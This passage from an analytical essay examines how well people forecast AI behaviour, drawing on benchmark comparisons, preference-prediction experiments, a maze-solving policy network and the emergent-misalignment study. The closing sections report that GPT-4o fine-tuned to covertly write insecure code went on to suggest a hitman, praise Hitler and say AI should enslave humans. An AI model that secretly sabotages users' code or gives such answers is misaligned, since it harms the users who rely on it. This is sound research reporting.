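Participants gave an estimate before and after they saw the model's answer to another question. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: 57 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which its creators designed to be difficult for language models. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, participants usually didn't change their estimate, a pattern Vafa and colleagues call sparsity. For instance, a correct answer about a television sitcom is unlikely to affect what people expect of a model's arithmetic.

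To find pairs that changed people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses and used it to choose later questions. The full set of judgments contains far more changes of mind than random pairs would produce, so it can't be used to estimate how often people change their minds.

Sparsity is a problem for the ability model if it includes only one general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but largely separate from ability in literature. The survey otherwise fits their model fairly well. BERT's predicted chance that a person would change their mind averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about color probably wouldn't affect expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might. The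 table above shows the same asymmetry, with success on an easy task moving the expectation by 2 points and failure moving it by 16.

### How much worse did the larger models do?

The finding that larger models did worse where mistakes mattered more needs some qualification. Vafa and colleagues compared the beliefs people would form about eight models with the models' actual answers. Their score gives wrong answers more weight the surer a user wants to be before relying on the model. For a user who wants to be at least 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. It came last only at 99%, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392.

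The difference is small and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. BERT generated the beliefs in this comparison by imitating the survey responses, so they didn't come directly from people. The survey didn't name a model, so participants couldn't use anything they knew about GPT-4.

The overall level of the scores may matter more than the ranking. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. Scores near 0.38 imply that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

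### Whether human difficulty predicts the failures of newer models

Projection produces errors only where the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for AI. If ChatGPT had mostly failed the problems that people fail, participants who lowered their forecasts for those problems would have been right. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, partly for this reason. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid these errors, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

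The models in these studies are also several generations old. Their successors are much better at hard tasks, but that doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. By 2024, some language models could apparently add 50-digit numbers but gave a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 tasks meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four closely related versions, and a family was included only if at least three of four people solved its original version. People averaged 90.8% on the originals without using tools.

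The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of its single attempts right, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4%. Leading models now rarely fail on easy tasks, even on a test designed to find such failures. But human difficulty is a misleading guide to where the remaining failures are. In the larger pool of candidate tasks, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). In the final test, the models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83% on visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly opposite orders. Within the final test, models did slightly worse on the originals that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that only three had solved (93%).

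The way Kelly and colleagues chose the tasks probably exaggerates the negative correlation. They kept a task only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. These criteria remove most of the tasks that are easy for both people and models or hard for both, which are the tasks that would produce a positive correlation. The benchmark is good evidence that models still fail at tasks people find easy and that many of these failures are visual, but it can't be used to estimate how human and AI difficulty relate across everything people ask models to do.

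The families also test whether models generalize from one question to a very similar one. A person who solves three versions of a simple puzzle will usually solve the fourth. When one of the top 12 models failed any version in a family, it failed only that version in 61% to 85% of cases. Models solved all four versions only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than they would have if failures on the four were unrelated. Some failures followed a pattern across models. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and had little trouble with the other three. Reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic, so whatever made that version hard for the models wasn't obvious to people.

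*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a more extreme gap on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops and connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Both models have newer versions, which may do much better.

### Where human difficulty is still a useful guide

The results are different for language tasks. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) used Dutch puzzles in which three clues describe different senses of one word. One answer is *advocaat*, which can mean a lawyer or an egg-based drink and is also the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles, and the table shows the models' accuracy by how many of the three people solved the puzzle.

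| Model | No one solved it | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Each model did better on puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-4.1 failed the hardest group about three times as often as the easiest, and the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, failed it about six times as often. Human difficulty therefore does not seem to be becoming less relevant, although the gap in solve rates between the two groups shrinks from 47 points for GPT-4.1 to 23 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who expected models to find hard what people find hard would have ranked these puzzles well by difficulty. If they had also expected GPT-5.6 Sol to fail wherever people did, they would have been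 far too pessimistic, since it solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles that all three people had failed.

*HUME* (2025) also found a positive relationship. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5. With so few data points, these figures are imprecise, but they are far from −0.64.

Even when tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for models, there are exceptions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with restrictions on spelling. Human and model difficulty were moderately related, but the models missed "loll" 98% of the time, although 83% of people found it. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to be more similar between models than between any model and people. If that is generally true, one model's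 failure at a task may predict another model's performance better than human performance does.

Other measures of human difficulty may not predict what AI systems find hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with the human grades. It advises practitioners to "avoid anthropomorphizing item difficulty". But grader agreement doesn't measure human difficulty in the sense used here, because graders can disagree about an easy question if its marking scheme is vague.

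Forecasters also cannot rely on a model's estimate of which tasks people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tended to converge on similar estimates of difficulty, which differed from students' actual results.

One possible explanation for the mixed evidence is that human difficulty predicts AI difficulty when the same thing makes a task hard for both. In the Dutch puzzles, answers that were common words were easier for both people and models, presumably because both had encountered them more often. In the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers involved misperceiving an image, usually by miscounting or misjudging a position, although most people can count and judge positions with little effort. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the related argument that people have poor intuitions about AI because it lacks abilities, such as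 monitoring its own performance and correcting mistakes, that people have and therefore take for granted when they generalize from one task to another.

This explanation doesn't fit ChatGPT 3.5's results on school mathematics. Its failures were unrelated to how hard the problems are for people, even though harder problems generally require more advanced knowledge and more steps, which one might expect to trouble the model as well as people. So a forecaster would do better to check whether human difficulty predicts failures for the particular model and kind of task than to assume that it does or doesn't.

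It is also unclear how strongly people now expect AI to find hard what people find hard. Both Kelly and colleagues and van Noord and Voors measured how people and models performed, but didn't ask people to forecast the models' results. The forecasts of ChatGPT's mathematics date from December 2023, about a year after its release. People may since have learned that chatbots can solve hard mathematics problems and still miscount the mugs in a picture. Or they may have learned only that chatbots have become more capable, which in the ability model would raise their expectations for both tasks.

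## Expecting AI to choose as people do, or as its user hopes

Many decisions that people hand to AI systems have no correct answer. Someone who lets an AI system invest their savings might expect it to take as much risk as most people would, as much as they would take themselves, or as much as they told it to take. These expectations are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but they fail in different circumstances. If the system chooses as the average person would, it will surprise a user with unusual tastes, and even if it knows the user's tastes, it may not follow their instructions.

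He and colleagues separate the expectations about most people and about oneself with a simple model:

predicted AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × AI's bias

The AI's bias is the difference between its choice and the average human choice, and *r* is the share of that difference that the predictor anticipates. Self-projection, *ρ*, is the weight that people give to their own tastes. Both *r* and *ρ* run from 0 to 1, and an accurate predictor has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. Across a population, the mean of people's own choices is the average human choice, so self-projection changes individual predictions but not their mean.

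### Predictions of GPT-4o's choices

In January 2025, 300 American adults made nine decisions for themselves. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had made the same decisions for a human user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
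|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Wager from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days (150–400) worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 |
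| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0–100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.)

He and colleagues place the average prediction on a scale from 0 (the average human choice) to 1 (GPT-4o's average choice). The results range from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's in every problem. The scale does not show direction. In the first wager, participants expected the AI to be slightly bolder than people, but it was much more cautious. In the other eight problems, the average prediction differed from the human average in the same direction as GPT-4o's choices.

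People who chose differently themselves also made different predictions about the AI. In the problems about wagers and gifts, a person who staked or gave 10 tokens more than someone else predicted that the AI would stake or give about 3.5 to 5 tokens more. Participants who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a cooperation rate about 15 points higher than those who defected did.

To check whether participants were simply repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers also asked them to predict how much the AI would give from 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. People who had been generous in the other gift problems expected the AI to be more generous in this one. Their choices in any one of those problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in predictions, while their choices in either gambling problem explained at most 4%. Participants therefore seem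 more likely to have projected their own generosity onto the AI than to have repeated a remembered answer.

He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI as models change. All participants were predicting the same average answer, so predictions that vary with the predictor's tastes can't all be right, however well the AI chooses. If an AI knew a lot about its user, some of that user's projections would be accurate, but only for the tastes it knew about.

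In the follow-up experiment, self-projection was on average 0.87 times as strong for AI as for other people. But average predictions were much more accurate for people than for AI. Participants gave away 20 of 100 tokens and predicted that others would give 24. In addition, 55% cooperated, and they predicted that 56% would.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people only think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, partly because they project their own way of deciding more onto other humans than onto algorithms. In these results, that difference in projection seems small when the algorithm is a chatbot. And if people feel more confident predicting other people's choices than a chatbot's, that confidence is at least partly justified, although predicting a choice is different from understanding how someone made it.

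Experience with AI made no clear difference to accuracy, even among participants who paid for a subscription. Participants showed slightly less self-projection when they spent longer than usual on a problem. The coefficient was typically around 0.4, and it was about 0.06 lower in those cases.

### How a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off

As He and colleagues prove, users who underestimate an AI's bias do not always benefit when its choices become closer to what people want.

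Suppose a user has to decide how much to give to a charity, but doesn't know how effective it is. They can spend time and effort finding out, give a default amount, or let an AI decide. Their loss from the donation is the square of its distance from the ideal amount, scaled so that the default amount has an expected loss of 1. The AI has accurate information about the charity's effectiveness but always gives too much, by a fixed amount. The user anticipates only half of that bias (*r* = 0.5).

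| | AI's bias | Loss the user expects from delegating | Actual loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 |
| Better-aligned AI | 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 |

The user doesn't delegate to the older AI, because the default amount seems to lose less (1 against 1.10), so the user never loses more than 1. The newer AI looks slightly better than the default, so the user delegates whenever research would cost more than 0.90, and then loses 3.61. A user who anticipated the whole bias would reject both systems and be equally well off whichever was available, so the harm comes entirely from the projecting user's decision to start delegating.

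If an AI suits the average person perfectly, users with very unusual tastes can tell that it doesn't suit them. But self-projection leads users with somewhat less unusual tastes to expect the AI to share those tastes more than it does, so they delegate to it. With *ρ* = 0.4, such a user can lose almost 2.8 by delegating, compared with 1 by choosing the default.

These results concern a mathematical model, and the experiment measured people's predictions without letting them delegate. Other evidence supports a link between predictions and delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were considerably more likely to hand a decision to it. After seeing its results, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. A user with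 a mistaken expectation might therefore keep delegating for some time.

### Expecting a chatbot to turn out as requested

People who write a chatbot's instructions may also expect certain behavior because they asked for it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot that gives emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with it, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales between opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the model's internal activity and found that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed.

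Karny and colleagues describe a pronounced optimism bias, but their results are more mixed. Participants overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. These five errors were optimistic. Four others concerned traits that the researchers class as neutral: participants expected a funnier, more casual, less serious and less formal chatbot than the scores indicated. The remaining two errors were pessimistic, as participants expected the chatbot to be less respectful and more antisocial than it scored. The eleven errors aren't independent, because a single rating covered each pair of opposing traits. Counted by pair, four of the eight fit the optimistic pattern.

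Even those four might not be wishful thinking. Everyone was designing a supportive chatbot, so most of the desirable traits were also ones they had requested. A participant who expected the chatbot to follow its instructions would make the same errors as a wishful thinker. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some people to design a deliberately unpleasant chatbot, or to predict the behavior of a chatbot that a stranger had designed.

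A larger question is whether the scores measure behavior at all. To build them, the researchers had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, respond to various situations under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers that its units pass to one another) in each case, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, **b**, for that trait. A chatbot's score is the extent to which the activations at the last token of its instructions, **a**, point in that direction:

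score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The score describes the model's state just after it has processed the instructions, before any user has written to it. The researchers tested the scores on instructions that another AI model had written to express each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five trait pairs, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). These tests show that the scores reflect what the instructions ask for, but not that a chatbot with a high honesty score goes on to be honest. The researchers saved the participants' conversations but didn't use them to check this.

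Participants' ratings are also hard to compare with the measured scores. A score of 1 corresponds to the strongest expression of a trait that the researchers obtained from a set of extreme instructions, but participants had no such reference point for a rating of 10. Somebody who rated their chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy wasn't necessarily wrong if it scored 0.5. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than they were.

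This problem affects correlations less, and they were positive for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). Participants whose instructions produced a higher empathy score generally expected more empathy. The study is therefore better evidence that people can roughly rank the effects of instructions than that they misjudge the strength of those effects.

### Confident explanations and correct answers

Users also hope the answers they get are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants didn't see.

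When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one chosen at random, they rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

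The overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have been too optimistic about these questions, even if their expectations were reasonable in general. It is harder to explain this way why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities differed fairly clearly between the two on the same questions.

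In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People rated answers as less likely to be correct when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. These ratings were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

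Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone a better one, although outside an experiment it might prompt them to look it up.

People may treat a model's long, confident explanation as they would one from a knowledgeable person. The study can't establish this, because no participants saw the same explanations labelled as human. But it does show that people's expectations of a model can depend on how it writes, even when the writing carries little information about whether the model is right.

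### What people expect of AI opponents

In games, people sometimes expect an AI to choose differently from a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the guessing game from the table above in groups of three. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all choose 0, because at any higher common guess each player would do better by going lower. Participants chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

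Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the AI systems, six said they expected the systems to reason their way to 0. Another four expected everyone to cooperate by choosing 0 and share the prize. Both systems (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50.

This large prediction error did not reduce the students' earnings, because every guess below 50, including 0, wins against two opponents who both choose 50. So earnings in a game can be a poor measure of how well people predicted their opponents.

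The difference between 29 and 23 is also uncertain, because students always played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the AI systems. Without the session that began with the relevant game against people, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The American adults in the earlier experiment predicted that the AI's guesses would average 49, about the same as their own. GPT-4o's average was 24, so they expected too little strategic reasoning from the AI, whereas the students who chose 0 expected too much. Recent models may justify higher expectations, at least in some games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports that leading models can show deeper strategic behavior than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. However, PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien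 logic of AI* describes a study in which models adapted to competitive situations but missed dominant strategies, which are at least as good as any alternative whatever the opponents do.

How people treat an AI opponent doesn't always reveal what they expect from it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less trusting, cooperative and fair when they knew the other player was GPT. They may have expected worse treatment from it, or seen no reason to be generous to software. The guessing game mostly avoids this ambiguity, because a player who wants to win needs only to predict the other guesses.

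### Whether human choices are the best available guide

Predicting AI systems as if they were people has a reasonable defense. Language models learn from human writing, so someone who knows nothing else about a model might do best to guess that it will choose as a person would. This doesn't require believing that the model has a mind. In practice, too, people's beliefs about AI's mental capacities can change without a matching change in how they use it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, found that a short video presenting AI as a companion led people to attribute more mental capacities to it, but didn't change how much they relied on its answers overall.

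Some evidence supports the defense. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies comparing AI and human play, quotes one study's finding that, on average, AI choices in several games were statistically indistinguishable from a random person's. In the experiment with GPT-4o, participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to people's made prediction errors about 8% smaller than other participants did, after adjusting for a few other differences.

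The defense does less well against a simple baseline, because the middle of the scale usually predicts the models' choices better than the average human choice does. A forecaster who knew nothing about people or AI could make that prediction, guessing 50 tokens out of 100, for example, or a 50% cooperation rate. For GPT-4o, the midpoint is closer than the average human choice in seven of the nine problems. He and colleagues also put the problems to three other models, and across all four the midpoint is closer in 25 of 36 cases. Sometimes the margin is tiny, and the midpoint has an advantage in the gift problems, where an even split is an obvious choice.

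One possible reason is that models learn from what people write and approve of, which can differ from what people do when their own money is at stake. Many people who would call an even split fair kept most of the tokens. If this is the reason, a forecaster could still use human judgment by asking people what they would recommend instead of what they would choose. This would have predicted GPT-4o's gifts fairly well, but it is not clear that it would have predicted its play in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated only 10% of the time.

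An AI system can also match people's average behavior while responding differently to circumstances. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection. GPT-4 also didn't respond to the chance that the game would continue, which strongly affects whether people cooperate. A forecast based on human play might correctly predict how often GPT-4 cooperates overall but be wrong about when.

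The models also differ greatly from one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. Out of 100 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stranger none, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, GPT-4o gave 49 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89. The participants weren't told which model they were predicting, and no single guess could have been close for all four. So some of what looks like projection onto GPT-4o may be a sensible response to not knowing the model. For the first wager in the table, the participants predicted 36 tokens, which is much closer to the four models' average of 41 than to GPT-4o's 12.

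Even someone who knows the model and has seen one of its choices might mispredict another. When the experimenters doubled every token for the recipient, people's average gift rose only from 27 to 29, but Gemini 1.5 Flash went from giving nothing to giving 87.

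## Distribution shift between what was observed and what is predicted

The change in the terms of Gemini 1.5 Flash's gift is an example of distribution shift, in which the new conditions may be unfamiliar to the system, the forecaster, or both.

### System shift and forecaster shift

A distribution here means a range of situations and how often each comes up. A system shift occurs when the situations a forecast covers differ from those in the system's training data, and a forecaster shift occurs when they differ from those in which the forecaster has watched the system.

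A shift away from the model's training data and a shift away from what the forecaster has observed often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a translation model trained only on news translates 95% of news sentences and 60% of lines of poetry correctly. One forecaster has watched it translate a lot of news, and another a lot of poetry. Each expects it to be right as often on the next text as on the texts they have seen. The table gives their expected log loss.

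| Next text | Forecaster who has seen news (says 95%) | Forecaster who has seen poetry (says 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Poetry | 1.23 | 0.67 |

Poetry is a system shift no matter who makes the forecast, because it is unfamiliar to the model. A forecaster who has seen the model's results on poetry still predicts them as well as anyone could, since 0.67 is the lowest expected loss possible when the success rate is 60%. When the same forecaster predicts news, which is familiar to the model but not to the forecaster, the loss is 0.33 above the minimum.

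All of the avoidable loss in the table comes from forecaster shift. System shift matters because it often changes how well the model does. If the model were equally good at translating poetry and news, seeing only one of them would not increase a forecaster's loss.

Fine-tuning can create a distribution shift for a forecaster even when the prompts stay the same, because the forecaster has only observed an earlier version of the model.

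### A mouse that trained with the cheese in one corner

TurnTrout's team created a system shift for the maze network described earlier by moving the cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for research on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but differs from the one its developers intended. The network's input is an image of the whole maze, and it has no memory. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the network got a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese.

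Several goals fit this training about equally well. The mouse could go to the cheese wherever it is, or head for the top right and look for cheese there. Because the cheese was always in the top right, both rules would have earned much the same reward, so training did little to favor one over the other. The rules lead to different behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else.

Most of the readers who replied to TurnTrout expected some mixture of the two. One, who had already talked to the team, thought the mouse would go to the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. Another also expected a distance threshold. A third predicted that the mouse would reach the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the top-right region. A fourth thought it would go straight to the cheese in small mazes but head for the top right first in large ones.

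*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, published in March 2023, reported results for mazes with a decision square, a fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top-right corner. Without such a fork, the mouse passes the cheese on its way to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes with a decision square, and four distances helped to predict when it would. One reader had answered a more detailed set of questions about the same distances, so that reader's forecasts can be scored.

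| Distance | What makes the mouse more likely to reach the cheese | Reader's probability for "shorter" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | Shorter | 70% | 0.36 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | Shorter | 73% | 0.31 |
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | Shorter (the strongest effect) | 90% | 0.11 |
| Decision square to top-right corner, in a straight line | Longer | 35% | 0.43 |

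The reader's average loss is 0.30, much better than the 0.69 for always saying 50%. Four related questions are too few to show much skill, but the reader gave the correct answer more than a 50% chance on all of them, including the last, which the team got wrong. The team had expected a mouse far from the corner to be less likely to go for the cheese, because its situation is less like the ones in which it used to find cheese. That is true when this distance is considered alone, but the effect reverses once the other three are held constant, and the team could not explain why.

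The team correctly predicted the effect of straight-line distance, or how close the cheese looked on the image. Both straight-line and walking distance affected the mouse's behavior, and walking distance mattered more. If the mouse's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, only walking distance would have mattered. The reader who had talked to the team expected only straight-line distance to matter.

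Other predictions also missed. In one maze the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then went to the corner, which doesn't fit a simple rule that it goes to the cheese once it is within five squares. One reader gave an 80% chance that the network has a single goal that it plans to reach. The team had expected two goals, one for cheese and one for the corner, and for a while it dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. It later decided that the network's goals were more complex than those two.

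Readers were better at predicting whether the team could make the mouse ignore cheese. Three of them, including the one who gave the earlier 92% forecast, thought it at least 85% likely that editing the network's activations would work. The team recorded how the activations changed when cheese appeared in a maze, then subtracted that difference as the mouse moved. The mouse ignored the cheese most of the time.

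These readers had some help, since TurnTrout had told them that the network came from research on goal misgeneralization, which suggested that it would not simply find the cheese. They were also a handful of volunteers on a specialist forum. Even so, they got much of the general pattern right by thinking about what training had rewarded, so a system shift doesn't make good forecasts impossible.

Samples from the new conditions allowed more exact forecasts. The team fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Using the four distances, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 69.1% of the time, so using the distances removed nearly half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

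### A model that trained on insecure code

Forecasters did worse with a language model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

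It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested taking expired medicine to feel woozy. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

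The researchers asked the model each of eight questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

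- Models that trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Neither did models that trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.
- Models that trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly continued to refuse such requests.

Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention the code seems to imply matters, as well as the code itself.

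The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers had selected the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The team found the effect by accident. In an exchange reproduced in the blog post *On emergent misalignment*, Betley explains that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When asked if they were aligned with human values, the insecure-code models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, and *Finding emergent misalignment* says the team would quite likely have missed it with the smaller dataset.

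### The survey before the results came out

Before releasing the first version of the paper in February 2025, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, wrote in the announcement that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it "a little survey" in a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and says that people did not expect the result.

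We can reasonably conclude that the result surprised most of the researchers the team asked. But the announcement gives no sample size or average ratings, so we can't estimate what share of the field would have failed to predict it. We also can't calculate log loss, because respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities.

The mixed list was a good idea because respondents couldn't tell which results were real, whereas TurnTrout's readers could guess from the questions that something unusual had happened. But detailed outcomes are always less likely than general ones, so a researcher who expected bad behavior to spread somewhat beyond code could still be surprised that the model praised Hitler. To interpret the ratings, we would need to know whether respondents found the alternatives on the list less surprising.

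After the release, some people online said that the result was obvious. Evans pointed one of them to the survey, and the person answered that they disagreed with the researchers in it. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, claimed to have predicted the result but was still surprised by it. According to *On emergent misalignment*, Fraser had actually predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which is much less specific.

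The journal's referees disagreed too. In the *Peer Review File*, one called the result very surprising. Another first described it as "an unexpected generalisation effect", but later argued that it wasn't surprising, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. Betley and colleagues replied that giving harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question is different from failing to refuse a harmful request. Both referees already knew the result, so their opinions don't show what they would have predicted.

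### Why the misbehavior might spread

In an online discussion, Evans wrote that he would have expected the model to stay helpful and harmless on ordinary prompts, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves a model's abilities outside the fine-tuning data. This is a forecaster shift, because experience with ordinary fine-tuning was a poor basis for predicting the effect of 6,000 examples of an assistant quietly harming its users.

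Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, offers an explanation similar to the one for the maze. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a helpful one, so training on each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The assistant could fit the fine-tuning data by becoming malicious only when it writes code, but the data contain no examples of good behavior elsewhere, so nothing in them stops the change from spreading.

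A small calculation shows why fine-tuning might even favor the broad change. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, an assistant has a 98.9% chance of being helpful in everything, a 1% chance of being malicious in everything, and a 0.1% chance of being malicious only in code. The helpful assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time, and the other two do so 80% of the time. After three insecure answers in a row, Bayes' rule gives a 91% chance that the assistant is malicious in everything and a 9% chance that it is malicious only in code. More insecure code can't change this ten-to-one ratio, because both malicious assistants write it at the same rate.

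In the interview, Evans similarly argues that an assistant that is malicious in Python but ethical about everything else has a low prior probability, because the model would rarely have seen such a strange personality in its pre-training data. Fine-tuning isn't literally Bayesian updating, though, and most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Evans also doesn't know of anyone who used an argument like this to predict the effect beforehand.

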